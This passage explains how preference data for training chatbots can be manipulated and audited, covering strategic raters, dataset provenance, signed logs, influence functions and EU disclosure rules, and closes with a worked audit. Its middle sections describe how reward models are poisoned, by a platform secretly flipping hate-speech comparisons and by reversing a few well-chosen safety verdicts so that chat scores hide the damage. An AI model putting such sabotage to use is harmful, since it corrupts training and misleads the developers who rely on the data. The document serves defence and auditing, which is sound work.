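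### Raters who want to change the model

Some raters care more about what the chatbot will say after training than about payment. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that raters become strategic once they understand how a developer combines their answers. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters do.

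Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing methods for combining different people's preferences are not strategyproof. One of their examples has two raters and two options. These could be two styles of reply, where the first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Style A has some of both and is worth 0.5 to each rater, for a total of 1. Style B is briefer but has no warmth, so it is worth 0.75 to the first rater and nothing to the second. A developer who trains for the highest total value chooses A.

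The first rater can do better by pretending to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity. A then appears worthless to her, so its total falls to 0.5 and B wins with 0.75. She gains 0.25 and the other rater loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with more raters, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

The researchers proved that, without further assumptions, any fully strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case, where k is the number of raters. For ten raters, that is at most a tenth. The proof builds on a classic voting theorem, which says that a strategyproof rule must either let one fixed person always decide or always choose between the same two options. The loss is smaller when raters largely agree.

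They therefore proposed a method that is only approximately strategyproof and needs no payments. It estimates how much each rater values each feature of a reply, such as warmth, and takes the median across raters. Suppose five raters give warmth weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The mean is 0.38 and the median is 0.3. If the last rater exaggerates to 9, the mean rises to 2 but the median stays at 0.3. To allow for errors in the estimates, the method chooses the model that does best under the least favourable plausible weights.

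Ignoring constants and smaller terms, the most a rater can gain by lying is √(d/n), multiplied by a measure of how well the rater's comparisons cover the possible models. Here d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons per rater. The trained model falls short of the best possible one by at most about:

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The second term is also multiplied by a measure of how well the data cover the best model. Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second. Going from 100 raters to 400 halves the first term, but each rater must make 16 times as many comparisons to keep the second from growing. Reward models can use thousands of features, so these guarantees may mean little for someone who rates a few hundred pairs.

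The guarantees also assume that a rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known features and that the developer can adjust each feature independently, but in practice warmer replies are often longer. Taking the median also ignores how strongly people feel. If 70 raters don't care whether a reply mentions side effects and 30 care a great deal, the median weight is zero. The first term in the formula assumes that the median approaches the mean as the number of raters grows, which would not happen here.

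*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) suggests that raters have less room to manipulate training if they can't exaggerate. In its idealised case, raters can change only which answer they choose, not how strongly they seem to prefer it, and RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule that settles each issue by a separate vote. But ordinary raters can show how strong a preference is by how consistently they choose one kind of answer, so someone who mildly prefers warmth can exaggerate by choosing the warmer reply every time.

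A strategyproof method can still be swayed by raters who are paid to favor an outcome. If an employee of a rice-cooker company wants the chatbot to recommend its product, he does best under such a method by reporting that preference accurately. Using the median limits his influence alone, but 30 such employees among 100 raters would move it to roughly the 71st percentile of the honest raters' weights. If more than half the raters worked for the company, they could set the median to any value.

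## How can the origin of training data be checked?

No payment rule can tell a developer that half its raters work for one company, but a record of who they are and who pays them might. Researchers call such a record provenance. For each label, rating or line of dialogue, an auditor would want to know five things:

| What to record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Who made it | Whether a hundred votes came from a hundred people |
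| What they gained by it | Whether a quick or false answer paid better than a true one |
| Which tools they used | Whether an AI model supplied the answer |
| What instructions and options they saw | Whether an odd answer followed from an odd rule |
| Who changed it later, and how | Whether someone filtered, translated or reversed it |

Knowing where an answer came from helps determine how much weight it deserves, but can't prove that it is true. Suppose an independent rater who is right 70% of the time votes for reply B, which recommends a rice cooker. That vote shifts the odds towards B being the better reply by 7 to 3. The same vote from an employee of the cooker's maker, who would have chosen B anyway, leaves the odds unchanged, although B may still be better. Even a volunteer with no stake, clear instructions and no AI help can be sincerely wrong, for example in believing that rice left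 out overnight is safe to eat.

### What dataset documentation leaves out

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes two standard forms that researchers have proposed for this information. A datasheet covers why the creators made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and who maintains it. A data statement includes more about people, such as the demographics of the speakers and annotators. Both describe a dataset as a whole, so a datasheet that gives raters' average pay won't identify the 30 raters who also worked for a rice-cooker company.

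Documentation also gets lost as people copy and combine datasets. Mahari and colleagues traced 1,858 text datasets back to their creators and compared the licences with those on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share data. More than 70% had no licence listed. Of the Hugging Face licences they checked, 66% were in a different category from the creator's licence, and were often more permissive. By searching papers and repositories by hand, they reduced the share without a licence to 30%.

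*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a later audit by the same initiative, traced 3,916 datasets further back, to the websites and AI models that supplied the content. Only 21% of the text, by length, carried a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% came from datasets with at least one source that had a non-commercial restriction. Creators of datasets containing AI-made text most often named the generator as "ChatGPT, version unspecified".

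These figures cover licences and sources, so a dataset with the wrong licence may still have excellent labels. But creators have a legal reason to record licences, and if that information is lost so often, details such as what raters earned are probably lost at least as often.

### When the platform alters the answers

Even when a developer pays honest raters well, their data can be altered before training. Many developers use ready-made RLHF platforms, which train a reward model on the customer's comparisons and then train a chatbot. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, showed how such a platform could sabotage its customers. Their platform included a small program that recognised comparisons involving hate speech and swapped the winner and loser in some of them before training, so customers working on other subjects would notice nothing.

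They tested the attack on 6,192 comparisons, a quarter of which contained hate speech. Reversing a quarter of the hate speech comparisons, about 390, lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.7% to 63.7% and another's from 66.7% to 65.6%. A customer could easily attribute such small drops to chance. Yet the altered reward models gave higher scores to a test set with many hateful texts, and chatbots trained with those models moved away from what the customer wanted.

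All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the size of the shift varied without a clear pattern. Entezami and Naseh did not accuse any existing platform. Their experiment concerned training software, but a labelling vendor could reverse answers in the same way, since it also holds them before the developer sees them.

A chain of custody, an unbroken record of everyone who has held or changed the data, can expose this kind of tampering. It relies on hashes, short fingerprints that software computes from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a different hash. Suppose a rater's app uses a secret key to sign the hash of each answer before sending the answer to the vendor. If the vendor then swaps A and B, the answer no longer matches its signature.

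The vendor could also delete answers it dislikes. To make deletions detectable, each log entry can include the hash of the previous one, so that the entries on either side of a gap don't match. A vendor that controls the whole log could recompute the later hashes to hide the gap, but if it has to send the developer the latest hash every day, the recomputed hashes won't match those already sent.

Answers must be signed on the rater's device, because a vendor that signs them on arrival can alter them first, and the log will then preserve the altered version. Even a valid signature from the device doesn't show whether the rater was bribed.

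### Identity checks and AI detectors

A digital signature shows which key signed the data, but one person can hold fifty keys. Checking passports or bank accounts makes it harder for one person to run fifty accounts, but people can still verify an account and rent it out. These checks also don't reveal motive, so thirty real employees of the rice-cooker maker would pass unless the developer also asked who employed them.

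Much of the burden of recording names falls on honest raters. A file that links names to thousands of ratings could expose people's religious or political views if it leaked. Some people would refuse to take part, and those who stayed might be less representative.

A separate company could check identities and give each contributor one pseudonym for the whole project. The developer could then count contributors and examine their records without learning their names. However, a long list of someone's opinions and working hours may be enough to identify them.

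Detectors of AI-written text are harder to rely on, and are unreliable according to the internal OpenAI project documents that Cox described. Even a good detector can wrongly flag many human-written answers when AI use is rare. Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-written answers and 5% of human-written ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are AI-written, it flags 90 correctly and 45 wrongly. If only 20 are, it flags 18 correctly and 49 wrongly. Detectors don't help with preference comparisons, where raters click instead of writing.

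### Tracing behaviour back to examples

An auditor can also start with something a trained model does and look for the examples that taught it. The direct test is to remove an example, train the model again and see what changes, but repeating this for every example would cost far too much. Influence functions estimate the result from a model that developers have already trained:

influence of example z on answer q ≈ g(q) · H⁻¹ · g(z)

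Here g(z) is the direction in which the model's error on example z changes fastest as its parameters change, and g(q) is the corresponding direction for answer q. If the two directions are similar, training on the example also makes the answer more likely. H describes the error's curvature in different directions. It is too large to compute for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three approximations on small language models. For a fact such as "Paris is in France", they removed the sentences that contained both names, along with some that contained only one, and trained a second model without them. For facts that only the first model had learned, they then checked whether the influence scores pointed to the sentences linking the two names.

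At best, only 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained both names in one collection of text, and 26% in another. The methods did better with some grammatical patterns, reaching 86% for one. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top results from one method contained only one of the names, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

Those sentences may still have helped the model learn. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on well-documented facts by only three to four percentage points, so models often got the fact right without them. But an auditor who wants to know where a falsehood came from needs the sentence that states it. Simple word matching sometimes finds that sentence more reliably than gradient-based methods do. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that word matching does better on some benchmarks and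 worse on others.

Influence functions are especially weak against coordinated attacks because they estimate the effect of removing one example at a time. If 500 false comparisons all train the model toward the same behavior, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may get a low score even though together they determine the model's output.

Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken scores could lead to unfair payments or blame. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) adds that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. An auditor should therefore choose the method before seeing the results.

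Influence estimates have been more useful for the narrower question of which comparisons pull a reward model away from a small set of trusted judgements. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) reversed 6.56% of the verdicts in a set of 15,000 real comparisons to favour long answers. Their method ranked a reversed comparison above an untouched one 80% of the time, against about 60% for other statistical methods. When the reversals favoured flattery, it did so 71% of the time.

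They also searched the original data for a bias towards length. Human reviewers judged the verdict wrong in 47 of the 100 most suspicious comparisons, right in 38 and too close to call in 15. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 wrong. The method is therefore useful for choosing comparisons for human review but poor at correcting them automatically, since reversing all 100 verdicts would have fixed 47 and made 38 correct ones wrong.

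Fifty trusted comparisons were enough, but they had to resemble the data being audited. When Min and colleagues took the trusted set from another dataset, the figure fell from 80% to 62%. The auditor also has to suspect a particular bias in advance, because the trusted comparisons must be free of it.

### Describing what raters rewarded

Other tools can bring up biases that nobody thought to look for. Findeis and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, condensed preference data into a short list of written principles. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a more detailed method:

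1. They turned both answers in each comparison into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracted one from the other.
2. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference using a few features, about four out of a possible 32.
3. A language model read pairs in which a feature was strong and described it in words, such as "uses emojis".
4. A statistical model estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

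In the votes from LMArena, refusing a request had the largest effect, lowering an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19 points. Raters in a dataset from Anthropic had the opposite preference about refusals, and complying with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. A developer who combined the two datasets would be training on contradictory judgments.

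Movva and colleagues then reversed the verdicts in 1,000 LMArena comparisons in which one model had refused and the other had typically produced something unsafe. A reward model trained on the changed data chose the safe answer in 46.2% of test questions, up from 8.9%. Random guessing would score 25%. The model's other abilities did not suffer. The original voters may have been sincere, so the change overruled their preferences more than it corrected errors, and it should be documented in the dataset's record.

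The tool's descriptions can be misread. In another dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions, so the result didn't show that raters disliked the subject. The tool can also report a by-product as a preference, as it probably would with the word "AI" in Hahm and colleagues' tampered data.

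In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined the reward model rather than the text. They trained reward models on about 102,000 comparisons, mostly about safety, and used a sparse autoencoder to break down the models' internal activity into 16,384 features. They then used the 32 features they identified as clearly related to safety to score each comparison by how much safer the chosen answer seemed than the rejected one. A low score suggests that the rater may have chosen the wrong answer.

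The researchers removed the most doubtful comparisons and trained new reward models. They also used the same ranking to find the comparisons that were most useful for training safety, and reversed their verdicts.

| Change to the data | Safety score, 1 billion parameters | Safety score, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30 | 94.86 |
| Remove the most doubtful 4% | 94.20 | 96.46 |
| Remove the most doubtful 10% | 93.42 | 95.76 |
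| Reverse 5% at random | 92.84 | 93.92 |
| Reverse the most useful 0.5% | 83.11 | 86.89 |
| Reverse the most useful 5% | 71.76 | 75.14 |

Cleaning the data helped a little, though part of the gain may be chance, because reversing 0.5% of verdicts at random, which should not help, also raised the smaller model's score, to 93.24. Sabotage had a much larger effect. Reversing about 500 well-chosen verdicts lowered scores by eight or nine points but barely changed the models' scores on ordinary chat, so a developer who tested only chat would have missed it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use their method as a guide.

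### What developers must disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the duty began. A developer that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

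The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to cover every stage of training, including alignment, so it covers preference data. But developers need to give only "minimal information" about data from their own users. They can describe a private dataset from a third party in general terms unless its existence is already public, and they don't have to reveal the exact mix of sources. The Commission's explanation of the form doesn't mention raters' pay, instructions or conflicts of interest. A developer that bought ratings from a game studio could apparently comply without explaining how the game rewarded its players.

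Compliance was slow at first. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for published summaries and found five by 12 January 2026, almost seven months before enforcement could begin. None came from a major provider.

The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 10 requires their developers to manage how they collect, label and clean data, to record where the data came from and to look for biases. Developers must also describe their labelling procedures in technical documentation, which goes to regulators, not the public. The rules don't specifically require a record of each rater's incentives, though a regulator could reasonably treat a motive to lie as a source of bias. The rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026,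 but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by more than a year.

Leading laboratories volunteer little about their human data. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT was fairly open, giving the number of contractors, the companies OpenAI hired them through and the number of comparisons. But by 2023, Mahari and colleagues were criticising OpenAI, Google and Meta for not disclosing what they had trained on. OpenAI said it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in training only after the GPT-4o update had gone wrong, and Cox's reporting made its contractors' rules on AI use public.

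### A worked audit

Suppose a game studio offers a developer 60,000 comparisons made by players of its fantasy game. For each one, a player chose the better of two replies by an AI-controlled merchant and earned ten coins. The developer wants to use them to train a chatbot that gives players advice, and hires an auditor to check the data.

1. The auditor starts with what players could gain. A rare sword costs 1,000 coins, or 100 choices. Someone who reads both replies needs 50 minutes to earn it at 30 seconds a choice, while someone who clicks every three seconds needs five, so she expects careless clicking. Some replies also recommend goods that players sell to each other. Anyone with a large stock of moonstone would profit if the chatbot told everyone to buy it.

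2. She checks the file against the signatures from players' devices. In 300 comparisons the winner is different, and the company that prepared the file can't explain why. She restores the players' original choices.

3. She looks for choices that players made without reading. In 9,000 cases they took less than two seconds, and 92% of those choices were the reply on the left. She sets all 9,000 aside, which leaves 51,000.

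4. She runs a tool like the one Movva and colleagues built. Players prefer jokes and short replies, which suits a merchant. Replies that recommend moonstone also win unusually often, taking 640 of the 1,000 comparisons in which only one reply recommends it.

5. She counts the people behind those votes. Forty accounts cast 400 of them, 380 for moonstone. Among everyone else, moonstone won only 260 of 600, or 43%. The identity service reports that six people own the 40 accounts, and the game's trading records show that they hold most of the moonstone.

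6. The six might own moonstone because they sincerely believe in it, so she checks the advice itself. The trading records show that most players who bought moonstone lost money. She removes the 400 votes because six people had cast them under 40 names, and notes that the advice was also bad.

7. She has the developer train one reward model with those 400 votes and one without, then compares their scores on new replies. This measures the votes' combined effect, which influence estimates could miss. If the models disagree only about moonstone, removing the votes has probably not damaged anything else.

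8. She draws a random sample of 200 remaining comparisons about the game's rules and asks the studio's designers to check them. They find 24 wrong verdicts, or 12%, which suggests a true rate of roughly 8 to 17%. In 20 of the 24, players had chosen the more confident reply. More votes wouldn't remove that bias, so she asks the studio for new comparisons in which both replies sound equally sure.

9. She records every change with its reason and keeps the original file, so that another auditor can reverse her decisions. In the datasheet, she writes that the ratings show what this game's players like in a merchant and that nobody has tested them for any other use.
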